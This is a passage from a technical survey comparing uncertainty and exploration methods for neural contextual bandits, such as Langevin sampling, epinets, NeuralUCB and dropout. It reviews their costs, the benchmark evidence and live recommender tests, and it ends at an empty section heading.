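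Each vector is fitted by regression to pure noise. Its predictions shrink towards zero where the system has many observations, because the noise averages out, and stay large where it has few. For linear models, about d log T vectors are enough to keep the variance in every direction between 0.5 and 1.5 times its correct value, with high probability.

That many vectors take up more memory than the exact d-by-d matrix, so the method is of little use for a small linear bandit. It is mainly used in deep networks, where all the vectors share the same hidden layers and each adds only a set of output weights. With 100 hidden units and a single output, ten vectors add 1,000 trainable weights and 1,000 fixed ones that act as a prior. Training uses a fixed number of gradient steps on a buffer of recent rounds, so the computation per update does not grow over time. The regret guarantee covers only the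 linear version.

### Langevin methods

Langevin methods store one network and turn its training into a random walk through the weights. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*, use the update

w ← w − eta ∇L(w) + √(2 eta/beta) e

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss over all past rounds, eta is the step size, e is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and beta controls the amount of noise. The gradient moves the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them moving around it. After enough small steps, the probability density of the weights at w is roughly proportional to exp(−beta L(w)). If L is the ridge regression loss, this is a normal distribution with mean A⁻¹b and covariance A⁻¹/(2 beta), so beta = 1/(2v²) gives the posterior from linear Thompson sampling. Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm then has the same d^(3/2)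 √T regret rate.

In each round, the algorithm continues from the previous weights, updates them for a set number of steps and chooses the item that the resulting network scores highest. Choosing takes one forward pass per candidate, but producing the sample takes a lot of computation. For example, a hundred steps, each on a batch of 512 past rounds, take 51,200 forward and backward passes. If the service updates the weights only between batches of visitors, it uses the same sample for everyone in a batch, so visitors with identical features see the same item, as they would under LinUCB.

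New items pose a further problem because their weights adjust slowly. Suppose two items have separate weights, one with a million showings and the other with 10. Each step multiplies the distance between an item's weight and its best estimate by 1 − 2 eta (n + 1) on average, where n is the item's number of showings. To keep the established item's weight stable, eta must be below about one in a million. If eta is one in ten million, the established item's weight loses most of its dependence on its starting point in about five steps, but the new item's weight takes about 450,000. A new item that starts with a low score could therefore go unseen for a long time.

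Preconditioning fixes this by scaling the gradient and the noise separately in each direction, so all the weights settle at about the same speed. The exact version uses the inverse of A, which a deep network does not have. Samplers for deep networks therefore use rougher estimates, such as running averages of squared gradients.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* tests several other refinements:

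- **Metropolis adjustment** sometimes rejects a step that increases the loss. This corrects the error caused by finite steps.
- **Variance reduction** computes gradients from small batches and corrects them with a full gradient from an earlier point.
- **Underdamped Langevin** gives the walk a velocity, which helps it cross uneven regions faster but needs more memory and tuning.

The study used only the plain Langevin update for neural networks because the more elaborate samplers required too much computation. Its "feel-good" bonus changes the target distribution rather than the sampler. For each past round, the bonus subtracts a multiple of the model's predicted reward, up to a cap, from the loss, which makes models that predict high rewards more likely. With exact sampling in linear bandits, this improves the regret bound from d^(3/2) √T to d√T.

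Small batches also add their own noise. Riquelme and colleagues note that the usual small-batch Langevin approximation is valid only if the step size shrinks to zero. A recommender with a shrinking step size would learn about new items more and more slowly.

### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop, a variational method from 2015, gives each weight its own normal distribution. It stores a mean and a standard deviation for every parameter, or 32,614 numbers for the example network. To draw a sample, it sets each weight to

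w = mean + standard deviation × e

where e is a new standard normal number. The system uses the drawn network to score all the candidates, so the extra cost per decision is one random number per weight.

Training minimises the same objective as in Gal and Ghahramani's argument for dropout, the prediction error of randomly drawn networks plus the divergence from the prior. The difference is that gradient descent adjusts the spread of each weight separately. For a single item with a linear model and v at 1, the part of the objective that depends on the standard deviation s is

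(n + 1)s²/2 − ln s

Its minimum is at s = 1/√(n + 1), the exact posterior value, so in this simple case the spread does shrink correctly as data arrive.

Reaching the minimum takes time, however. After 10 showings, the correct standard deviation is 0.30. If s starts at 1 and the step size is 0.001, s is still 0.82 after 20 gradient steps and 0.44 after 100. A system that acts before training has finished will then explore the item too much, though it can explore too little if s starts small. In the linear tests by Riquelme and colleagues, incomplete training did far more harm than ignoring the correlations between weights.

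### Epinets

An epinet is a small network that adds a random but consistent change to the predictions of a larger one:

prediction = base(x) + epinet(x, z)

The vector z holds a few random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (five in both Jeon and colleagues' system and Zhu and Van Roy's). Each value of z makes the network one particular model, much as an index selects one model from an ensemble. For Thompson sampling, the system draws z once per visitor and uses it for every candidate.

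The epinet has two parts:

epinet(x, z) = learned(x, z) + prior(x, z)

The prior part has fixed random weights. Each part takes x and z as inputs, outputs a vector the same length as z, and takes the dot product of that vector with z, so the epinet contributes nothing when z = 0. During training, the system draws random values of z and trains the whole network to predict the observed reward for each, so the learned part comes to cancel the prior part on familiar inputs, as in an ensemble with prior functions. Training the epinet does not alter the layers that supply its inputs, which makes training more stable.

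The main advantage of an epinet is that it can add few parameters. In Zhu and Van Roy's news experiment, it increased one network from 760,000 to 770,000 parameters and another from 1.51 to 1.52 million. Other designs add more. Jeon and colleagues' epinet has larger hidden layers and takes 1,152 numbers plus z as inputs, which works out to about 545,000 trainable parameters. Those 1,152 numbers combine descriptions of the user, the item and their interaction. Zhu and Van Roy made a similar choice because the last hidden layer of a prediction network may have discarded information that matters for uncertainty.

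The spread may shrink too fast because neither system adds noise to the rewards during training. In the single-item linear case, training on unaltered rewards gives a spread of v/(n + 1) after n showings, while the posterior's spread is v/√(n + 1). After 99 showings, the spread would be ten times too narrow. In a deep network, the spread also depends on how long training runs, and no theorem guarantees that it matches the posterior's.

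Prior functions and epinets have the same limitation as a shared neural-linear matrix. Two items with the same features always get the same prediction for a given z or model, so the method can be as confident about a new article as about an old one. Giving each item its own identifying vector lets the predictions differ.

### NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling

NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling extend LinUCB's formula to all the weights of a network, using the gradient g of the predicted reward with respect to those weights as the feature vector. A small change in the weights changes the prediction by approximately g' times that change, so the network behaves like a linear model with features g near its current weights. For the tiny network w₂ max(0, w₁x) with w₁x positive, g is (w₂x, w₁x). A neural-linear method would use only the second entry, which belongs to the output weight.

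NeuralUCB gives each item the score

f(x) + alpha √(g'G⁻¹g)

where f(x) is the network's prediction. The matrix G starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by gg'/m after each showing, where m is the number of units in each hidden layer. Neural Thompson Sampling uses the same width as a standard deviation and draws each item's score from a normal distribution around f(x).

Neural Thompson Sampling draws each item's score separately instead of drawing the weights, so it can explore similar items too much, as happened in the earlier example with ten new sports articles.

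Nabati and colleagues cite a regret bound for NeuralUCB that grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Neural Thompson Sampling has a bound of the same order. Both bounds also include a factor called the effective dimension, which roughly counts the directions in which the gradients vary. If the effective dimension grows quickly with T, the bounds are of little use.

The proofs assume extremely wide networks. Training such a network barely moves its weights from their starting values, so the gradients stay almost constant and G remains meaningful. In networks of ordinary width, features change during training, so G mixes gradients from different stages of training. This causes the same problem as in neural-linear bandits.

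The size of G is a bigger obstacle. Computing one bonus for the example network takes about 266 million multiplications, compared with 16,100 for a forward pass. Zhu and Van Roy calculate that G would need 745 terabytes for a network with ten million parameters. They therefore tested versions that use only the last layer's gradients. Keeping only the diagonal of G also saves memory, but it risks overconfidence about unfamiliar users.

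### Costs compared

In the table, P is the number of network parameters, m is the number of units in the last hidden layer, and J is the number of models in an ensemble. A pass is one run of the network for one candidate.

| Method | Stored in addition to one network | Cost of a sample | Cost of an update | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing | One pass per candidate | Ordinary training | Spread does not follow the amount of data on an item |
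| Neural-linear | An m × m matrix, shared or one per arm, and a log of rounds | One pass and about m² operations per candidate | About m² operations per response, and a pass through the log after retraining | Treats the hidden features as certain |
| Ensemble with prior functions | J − 1 trained networks and J fixed ones | One pass through a trained network and its prior function per candidate | J times ordinary training | A small ensemble can miss a good item |
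| Ensemble++ | J sets of output weights, their fixed priors and a buffer of rounds | One pass per candidate | A fixed number of training steps, with J noise targets per example | No guarantee for deep networks |
| Langevin | A log of rounds | Many gradient steps, then one pass per candidate | No separate update, because the gradient steps use the new data | Slow to explore the weights of items with little data |
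| Bayes by Backprop | P standard deviations | P random numbers, then one pass per candidate | Training on random draws, with many steps to converge | Unreliable when training stops early, and ignores correlations |
| Epinet | A small trained network and a small fixed one | One pass through the base network and the epinet per candidate | Slightly more than ordinary training | Spread may not match the posterior |
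| NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling | A P × P matrix | A forward and a backward pass and about P² operations per candidate | Ordinary training and about P² operations per response | Matrix too large for most networks, and theory assumes extreme width |

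## Benchmarks of regret and computing time

The regret guarantees for these methods cover linear models or extremely wide networks. For networks of ordinary size, most of the evidence comes from simulated bandits, many of which follow a design that Riquelme and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### Eight datasets turned into bandits

Most of the eight datasets began as classification tasks. Each row's features are the context, each label is an arm, and the algorithm receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right label and 0 for any other. In Covertype, for instance, the context is 54 features of a patch of forest, and the arms are the seven cover types that might grow there. Only Jester is about recommendation. Its context is a user's ratings of 32 jokes, its arms are eight other jokes, and its reward is the user's rating of the joke the algorithm picks.

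Every network had two hidden layers of 100 units and trained on batches of 512 past rounds after every 20 new rounds. Each algorithm tried every arm three times before choosing for itself. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times, shuffling the rows each time. They tested most methods with default settings, with settings tuned on the Mushroom data, and with settings tuned on Statlog, a set of space shuttle readings.

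The table gives each method's mean rank among the 53 versions, where lower is better, and its regret on five datasets as a percentage of the regret from random choice. Settings are the defaults unless the table lists others.

| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Dropout, tuned on Mushroom | 20.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 10.2 | 63.7 |
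| Neural-linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 69.7 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

The exact linear posterior had the best mean rank of all 53 versions, but ranks don't measure the size of the differences in regret. On Statlog, which requires a nonlinear model, its regret was eight times that of neural-linear.

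On Jester, every linear version had lower regret than every network, and only random choice did worse than neural-linear. Exploration made little difference, since a purely greedy linear model had a regret of 59.7 and the best method 58.6. The task is far from cold start, because the model starts with 32 of each user's ratings and the same eight jokes are available in all 19,181 rounds.

Dropout with default settings ranked slightly below the greedy network. Tuning on Mushroom improved its mean rank to 20.3, while tuning on Statlog improved it only to 26.4. The same tuning did not help the greedy network, which had mean ranks of 29.8 and 30.7, so the improvement is specific to dropout. Riquelme and colleagues used dropout both in training and in choosing arms, and they note that they had no version that used it only in training. The gain could therefore come entirely from better predictions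 rather than from exploration.

### The wheel problem

Because some of these datasets need little exploration, Riquelme and colleagues also designed a problem that requires it. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five arms:

- Arm 1 pays 1.2 on average everywhere.
- The other four arms normally pay 1.0. In the outer ring, at a distance of more than delta from the centre, each of them pays 50 in one quadrant.

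In recommendation, arm 1 corresponds to an item that everybody likes a little, and the other arms to niche items that small groups love. A fraction 1 − delta² of the contexts fall in the ring. When delta is 0.95, this is 9.75%, so each of the four niche arms is the right choice in about 2.4% of rounds.

With delta at 0.95, there is a 74% chance that none of the twelve initial tries of the niche arms (three per arm) pays 50, compared with 8% when delta is 0.5. If the niche arms have paid only about 1.0, a greedy policy keeps choosing arm 1.

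The table again gives regret as a percentage of that from random choice. The first row follows from the payoffs.

| Method | delta = 0.5 | delta = 0.9 | delta = 0.95 | delta = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 124 | 122 | 120 | 104 |
| Dropout | 44 | 101 | 108 | 104 |
| Greedy network | 25 | 90 | 105 | 104 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 6 | 91 | 103 | 102 |
| Dropout, tuned on Mushroom | 8 | 37 | 63 | 99 |
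| Neural-linear | 1 | 4 | 11 | 53 |
| Exact linear posterior | 2 | 5 | 11 | 58 |

A score can exceed 100 because random choice sometimes earns the payoff of 50, which a policy that always picks arm 1 never does. At 0.95, default dropout and the greedy network both scored close to that policy, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. At 0.5, dropout was clearly worse than the greedy network. Tuning reduced dropout's regret considerably, but it was still more than five times that of neural-linear.

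The linear model without a network did as well here as the neural-linear method, so the neural-linear method succeeded because of its exact posterior, not its network. A greedy linear model scored 103 at 0.95. Bootstrapping failed here, as it can with rare clicks, because no resample can contain a payoff of 50 if the log has none.

The wheel tests whether a method can find a rare good option, but its payoff of 50 greatly exaggerates how much reward a recommender usually loses by missing one. In a recommender, an excellent item might get two or three times as many clicks as an average one.

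### Running time

Riquelme and colleagues also timed each method. The table shows the lowest and highest total simulation times over the eight datasets, including training, relative to the greedy network.

| Method | Time relative to the greedy network |
|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Dropout | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Neural-linear | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 9 to 11 |
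| Bayes by Backprop | 1.3 to 46 |

The linear model was slowest on the US census data, as expected, since these data have 389 features and the model handles a 389 × 389 matrix for every arm. Neural-linear always works with 100 hidden features per arm, so its matrices don't grow with the number of input features.

The tuned ensembles used two or three networks and took between 0.6 and 1.9 times as long as the default greedy network. Their mean rank was almost the same as that of the ensemble of ten, so the extra seven or eight networks brought no clear benefit on these datasets.

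These figures include training time, so they do not measure how long a visitor waits. They also come from tasks with at most 14 arms and a network that takes little time to train. With thousands of candidates, scoring would account for more of the total.

### Markov chain samplers and the optimism bonus

The Langevin methods have improved since 2018, and *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* compared several of them in 2025. Its first tests used simulated problems in which a linear or logistic model is correct. The table gives regret after 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

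| Method | Linear, 20 weights | Linear, 40 weights | Logistic, 20 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 73 | 126 | 177 |
| Linear Thompson sampling, exact | 115 | 205 | 180 |
| Langevin | 63 | 129 | 203 |
| Langevin with Metropolis adjustment | 61 | 101 | 194 |
| Langevin with variance reduction | 73 | 19,237 | 216 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 19,879 | 31,171 | 2,899 |

Approximate sampling had lower regret than exact sampling on both linear problems. The exact sampler probably explored more than these problems needed, since LinUCB uses the same matrix and also had much lower regret than the exact sampler. The variance-reduced sampler worked well with 20 weights but failed with 40. Its corrections rely on a gradient from an earlier point, and the study attributes the failure to that gradient becoming out of date.

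The comparison also tested the "feel-good" bonus, which favours models that predict high rewards. According to the study's abstract, the bonus generally lowers regret in linear and logistic bandits, but the main results do not support this. At the standard size of 0.5, the bonus raised the regret of the basic Langevin method from 63 to 213 on the smaller linear problem and lowered it from 203 to 185 on the logistic one. A bonus of 0.1 cut the linear figure to 51, while a bonus of 1 raised it to 613. A service that chose the wrong size could therefore add far more regret than the right size would remove.

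The bonus looked better in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced it. The bonus lowered regret in that paper's simulation, which had no contexts and 100 weights. However, the prior gave the best arm's reward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while its true value was 1, ten standard deviations above the mean. Optimism is bound to help when the prior underestimates the best arm by that much.

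The 2025 study tested neural networks on six real datasets and averaged the results over five runs. "NeuralUCB" here means the version that needs less computation because it computes its bonus from the last hidden layer.

| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with bonus | Epsilon-greedy network | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 | 2,444 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 | 4,798 |
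| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 | 2,112 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 | 214 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 | 2,981 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 | 1,719 |

The epsilon-greedy network, whose share of random choices shrinks over time, had the lowest regret on three of the six datasets. On Covertype, its regret was 39% lower than that of the Langevin method, which takes a hundred noisy gradient steps per round to draw its sample. NeuralUCB was close to the best on four datasets but failed badly in some runs on Shuttle, where the standard deviation of its regret exceeded the mean.

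The study suggests that random batches and dropout add enough noise during training that exploration needs only a few random picks. This is plausible but untested. The comparison includes no purely greedy network, so it cannot separate the effect of the random picks from that of the training noise.

### Tests of joint predictions

A method's regret depends on the quality of its uncertainty estimates, but also on the quality of its predictions and on luck. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested the uncertainty estimates directly. Its benchmark uses small neural networks to generate random classification problems with two inputs and two possible labels. Each method trains on 1 to 1,000 examples and then predicts the labels of new ones.

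The benchmark scores predictions of single labels and of groups of ten. To score a group, it draws 1,000 models from the method, multiplies each model's probabilities for the ten observed labels, and averages the products. The loss is the average difference between the log of the true probability and the log of this estimate.

The group score can distinguish between methods that make the same prediction for any single click. Suppose all of one method's draws give every article in a new set a 5% click-through rate, while half of another method's draws give every article 1% and the other half give every article 9%. Both methods predict a 5% chance of a click on any one showing, but the probability of ten showings without a click is 0.60 under the first and 0.65 under the second. The second is higher because it includes the possibility that the whole set is unpopular.

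| Method | Loss on single labels | Loss on groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats labels as independent, so its loss on ten labels is roughly ten times its loss on one. Dropout and the ordinary ensemble had about the same ratio, so their draws contained almost no useful information about how labels vary together. Adding prior functions to the ensemble reduced its joint loss by a quarter but did not improve its predictions of single labels. The improvement was greatest when training data were scarce, as they are for a new item.

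Langevin sampling did best but took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) added an epinet with two hidden layers of 15 units to the same test. The epinet predicted single labels about as well as the other methods and predicted groups of labels better than the baseline network, with little computation.

Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling in a bandit with 1,000 arms and 50 features. They left out Langevin sampling because it would have taken too long. Over 50,000 rounds, methods with a lower joint loss had lower regret, while the loss on single labels had no significant correlation with regret. The correlation with joint loss is based on a handful of methods, so it may largely reflect the advantage of the ones with prior functions.

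The test also suits those methods, since a prior function is a random network and random networks generated the data. The ranking stayed the same when the generating network's width and activation function were changed, but every version was still a random network. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) applied the benchmark to another approximation and describes the benchmark as a "sanity check" of small, artificial tasks.

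With many features, random groups become less informative because their members are mostly unrelated. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) notes that the groups would have to be impractically large to compensate. It instead uses a shortcut called dyadic sampling, which fills each group of ten with repeats of just two inputs. This also brings the test closer to item cold start, because a new item's first ten responses all depend on its unknown appeal.

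### Trees and pretrained table models

*BFTS* (2026) applies Thompson sampling to Bayesian regression trees, another flexible alternative to linear models besides neural networks. The model for each arm adds up the predictions of 100 small decision trees, and a Markov chain samples whole sets of trees from the posterior. To save computing time, the algorithm reruns the chain only when 8 ln t, rounded up, has increased, which is fewer than 75 times in 10,000 rounds. In simulations with 12 runs each, BFTS did significantly better than standard bandits when rewards were nonlinear or depended on only a few of the features. But each arm needs its own set of trees, so a new item would start without using data from the other items.

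Gupta and colleagues avoid training on the bandit's data altogether. They use tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. Such a model reads a table of past examples along with a new case and predicts the outcome in a single pass, without changing its weights. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random sample of past rounds, with replacement, that is as large as the whole history.
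2. Give the sample to the pretrained model as its table of examples.
3. Ask the model to predict the reward of every arm, and choose the highest.

The benchmark converts eight classification datasets into bandits of about 10,000 rounds. The table gives the regret on five of them with a pretrained model called TabICL, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | NeuralUCB | Neural Thompson sampling | Ten bootstrapped networks | Bootstrapped TabICL |
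|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolet | 5,345 | 4,387 | 5,196 | 2,993 |
| Mushroom | 228 | 252 | 130 | 38 |
| Shuttle | 354 | 355 | 169 | 92 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,417 | 2,391 | 2,416 | 1,527 |
| Adult | 2,516 | 2,413 | 2,163 | 1,681 |

The gains are large, but most of them come from better predictions and not from better exploration. Gupta and colleagues also tested a greedy version, which gives the model the full history and always takes the arm with the highest prediction. With TabPFN, another pretrained model, the results were:

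| Dataset | Greedy | Bootstrapped | Change from bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 2,887 | 2,752 | −5% |
| Isolet | 3,777 | 3,575 | −5% |
| Letter | 4,481 | 4,074 | −9% |
| MNIST | 1,793 | 1,453 | −19% |
| Mushroom | 36 | 39 | +7% |
| Shuttle | 88 | 106 | +20% |

On Isolet, Mushroom and Shuttle, even the greedy version had lower regret than all three neural bandits. Given the variation between runs, bootstrapping clearly helped on Letter and MNIST and hurt on Shuttle, but the other differences could be due to chance. A greedy policy has more chances to overlook a good arm on Letter (26 arms) and MNIST (ten) than on Mushroom (two).

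Computing time is the main obstacle. On Isolet, which also has 26 arms, a round took 0.57 seconds with NeuralUCB, 1.10 with TabICL and 4.02 with TabPFN. Limiting the table to 2,000 past rounds cut the times for TabICL and TabPFN to about 0.65 and 1.5 seconds. Choosing the 2,000 rounds whose contexts most resembled the current one kept regret close to its level before the limit. Even 0.65 seconds is slow when a user is waiting for a page to load, and a recommender may have thousands of candidates instead of 26.

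### When training noise explores enough

Riquelme and colleagues concluded that the randomness of ordinary training often provided sufficient exploration, though not on the wheel. Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025), in *RIE-Greedy*, worked out why this can happen for boosted trees, a model that adds small decision trees one after another. Engineers usually hold back a random part of the data for validation and stop adding trees when the error on that part no longer falls. With two items and no features, the procedure is simple enough to analyse:

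1. Split the data at random into a training half and a validation half.
2. Start with a model that predicts the same click-through rate for both items.
3. Add a tree that moves each item's prediction towards its own rate in the training half.
4. Keep the tree only if it lowers the validation error, which happens when the same item leads in both halves.
5. If the tree stays, show the leading item. If not, the predictions are tied, so choose at random.

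Let g be the gap between the two items' click-through rates in the full data. The gaps in the two halves average to g, so the same item leads in both only if the training gap is between 0 and 2g. Over random splits, the training gap is roughly normal with mean g and standard deviation s, where

s² = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the items' click-through rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times they have been shown. The chance of dropping the tree is therefore twice the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −g/s. The trailing item is shown in half of those cases. With 100 showings each and rates of 60% and 50%, it has about a 7.7% chance of being shown, compared with about 7.8% under Thompson sampling with a flat prior. In a simulation with rates of 55% and 45%, the two methods had almost identical regret.

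The match requires both items to have enough clicks. Suppose a new item has been shown ten times without a click, and the established item has a click-through rate of 4%. As long as the established item has clicks in both halves, it leads in both halves under every split, so the tree always stays and the new item never appears again. Thompson sampling with a flat prior would still show the new item in 64% of rounds. Early stopping therefore explores well between items with long records but can fail for the items that most need exploration.

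The researchers also ran larger simulations based on about 200,000 marketing emails, each with one of 50 offers. They fitted a model to the real responses and used it to generate rewards. After 1,000 random emails, each algorithm chose offers in batches of 100 and retrained after every batch. The results depended on the setting:

- **Few features.** With two customer features and 18 offers, a greedy policy without early stopping did poorly, and early stopping improved it considerably. Two carefully tuned exploration methods did better still.
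- **Many features.** With all 113 customer features and stable tastes, every method performed about equally well, including the greedy policy without early stopping.
- **Changing tastes.** When customers' responses shifted partway through, models with early stopping adapted faster. They added fewer trees while the old and new data conflicted, which made their choices more varied. Further exploration brought little or no benefit.

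The second result agrees with the proof by Bastani and colleagues that varied users can make a greedy policy explore. It is weaker evidence about new items, because all 50 offers were available from the start and each had about 20 random trials. The simulation also used a success rate of about 6%, up from the real rate of 0.3%. At the real rate, the first 1,000 emails would have produced about three successes across all 50 offers, too few to rank them.

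The classification benchmarks have the same limitation. Their arms stay fixed, and most arms are the right answer for a substantial share of contexts, so even a poor initial model tends to try each of them somewhere. A new item that competes with established ones has neither advantage. On the wheel benchmark, where good outcomes were rare, the greedy network did no better than random choice.

Training noise also changes only when the system retrains. Suppose a service retrains once a day, and each new model has a 3% chance of ranking a new item first for the users who would like it. Those users would first see the item after 33 days on average. Thompson sampling with the same 3% chance would show it to about 3% of them on the first day.

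Li and colleagues advise engineers who add exploration to early stopping to start with a small share, such as less than 5% or 2% of choices. For a service with 10,000 visitors a day, 2% is 200 showings a day. If the service reserves them for 50 new items, each item gets four a day and reaches 100 showings in 25 days.

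## Results in recommender systems

Researchers have also tried dropout, ensembles and epinets on recommendation data, and a few services have tested such methods on real users. Each live test compared one exploring system with the service's existing system, so none shows whether dropout performs better or worse than another approximate posterior.

### Dropout for Twitter's advertisements

In *Deep Bayesian Bandits*, Guo, Ktena and colleagues (2020) tested dropout and ensembles for choosing advertisements, where every new campaign starts with no click data. Their simulation used 120 people's ratings of 300 ads, converted into clicks and non-clicks. Everyone had rated every ad, so the researchers could look up each person's response to whichever ad a method chose.

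Each user saw seven ads. The model picked ads at random for the first 20 users, and the researchers retrained it after every 20 users. The UCB versions scored each ad ten times, using ten dropout masks or ten networks, and ranked the ads by each ad's second-highest score. The last column shows how well the final model identified which ads in a held-out set users would click, where random guessing scores 0.5.

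| Method | Click-through rate compared with random choice | Accuracy on held-out ads |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +92% | 0.66 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +92% | 0.65 |
| Dropout, Thompson sampling | +95% | 0.64 |
| Dropout, UCB | +97% | 0.52 |
| Bootstrapped networks, Thompson sampling | +95% | 0.55 |
| Bootstrapped networks, UCB | +139% | 0.53 |
| Networks trained on the same data, UCB | +128% | 0.53 |
| Last-layer dropout, Thompson sampling | +68% | 0.63 |
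| Last-layer dropout, UCB | +82% | 0.52 |

Dropout throughout the network did little better than the greedy policy, and last-layer dropout, which takes much less computation to sample, did worse. Guo and colleagues suspected that networks with dropout need more training, so they pretrained the last-layer version on data from a greedy policy. With 500 passes through those data, its gain over random choice rose to 129%, close to that of the ten networks trained on the same data.

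However, the gain was 86% after 100 passes and only 61% after 200, which suggests that chance can change these results by tens of percentage points. One run through the simulation shows seven ads to each of 120 users, or only 840 showings, and the study gives a single figure per method. The bootstrapped networks' lead is therefore also uncertain.

For the live test, the researchers chose last-layer dropout with UCB and compared it with Twitter's greedy production model for two weeks. Each model served 2% of traffic and learned only from the ads it had served, with a new version every ten minutes. The exploring model applied dropout to 25 units and ranked ads by the fifth-highest of 100 masked predictions.

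The exploring model served 2% more ads, but revenue was flat, so revenue per ad fell by about 2%. Product metrics showed no direct improvement, and neither training nor serving became significantly slower. The main benefit was accuracy. On ads that Twitter had served at random, the exploring model scored 8.12 on a measure of improvement over a naive prediction, compared with 7.95 for the production model. The new architecture had not improved accuracy when both models trained on the same data, so Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to the data collected through exploration. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no margin of error, and in their simulation the methods with the most clicks had some of the lowest accuracy scores.

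The bonus also made the model predict too many clicks, which disturbed other parts of the advertising system, so the team multiplied every score by a constant. Dropout's spread grows with the size of the prediction, which may explain part of the overprediction. With 25 equal units and a dropout rate of 50%, taking the 95th percentile would raise every score by about a third without changing the ranking.

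An earlier live test of epsilon-greedy doubled the rate at which users dismissed ads or reacted badly to them, while last-layer dropout caused no increase. UCB may have avoided the worst ads because it requires a high prediction as well as high uncertainty, or just because it explored less.

### Email offers and unseen campaigns

In *Evaluating Deep vs. Wide & Deep Learners as Contextual Bandits*, Kocherzhenko, Kartha and colleagues (2022) used last-layer dropout to choose one of ten email offers. They generated 10 million artificial examples from 1,000 customers and 100 campaigns. The best offer depended on the angle between the customer and campaign feature vectors, and the network was given only some of these features.

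The network picked the best offer in 77.3% of test cases without a bandit algorithm, 79.3% with Thompson sampling and 80.2% with UCB. UCB used 100 dropout masks per decision and took about ten times as long as Thompson sampling, which used one.

These figures provide almost no evidence about exploration. The network trained on examples labelled with the best offer, so its choices had no effect on what it learned. Dropout during training probably reduced overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy was 2.9 percentage points without a bandit algorithm, 1.8 with Thompson sampling and 1.4 with UCB.

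In another test, more relevant to cold start, the researchers trained the network without a bandit algorithm on the first 80 campaigns and tested it on the other 20. Its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 63.2%. It had partly memorised which customers preferred which offers in particular campaigns, which did not help with new ones. The researchers did not test the dropout versions on unseen campaigns, where better uncertainty estimates would have been most useful.

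### News for new readers

In *Two-Stage Neural Contextual Bandits for Personalised News Recommendation*, Zhang, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2022) tested dropout on new users. They fitted a model of readers' clicks to logs from Microsoft News and used it to simulate responses. They removed the test users from the pretraining data, so the recommender began with no history for them.

In each of 2,000 rounds, one of 100 users arrived and received five articles. The recommender could compute at most 5,000 scores per round, so it could not score all 161,013 articles in the dataset. One-stage methods scored a random sample of 5,000 articles. Two-stage methods first scored all 285 topics, then used the remaining 4,715 scores on articles from the most promising topics.

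| Method | Average click-through rate, one stage | Average click-through rate, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Linear UCB with separate weights per user | 26% | not tested |
| Greedy network | 62% | 73% |
| Dropout with UCB | 63% | 74% |
| Additive UCB with shared weights | 76% | 84% |

Additive UCB adds separate LinUCB-style bonuses for the network's descriptions of the user and the article. All users share the same weights, so a click from one user helps the system recommend articles to the others. The version with separate weights for each user had to learn 64 weights per user from about 100 responses. With 1,000 users and about ten responses each, its click-through rate fell to 17%, barely above random choice.

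Dropout's lead over the greedy network was well within the variation between runs, but the test allowed little exploration with dropout. Zhang and colleagues estimated the spread of dropout's predictions from five masks and added only a tenth of that spread to the prediction. They used the same multiplier for every UCB method and tried other values only for their own method.

The simulated readers were also unusually easy to learn about. Each reader clicked on an article with a probability of either 90% or 10%, depending on whether the click model rated it above a threshold. A single response was therefore strong evidence, whereas in a service with a click-through rate of 5%, very little can be learned when a reader doesn't click. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of sharing weights than for how well any of the methods would explore a real catalogue.

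### Epinets on recommendation logs

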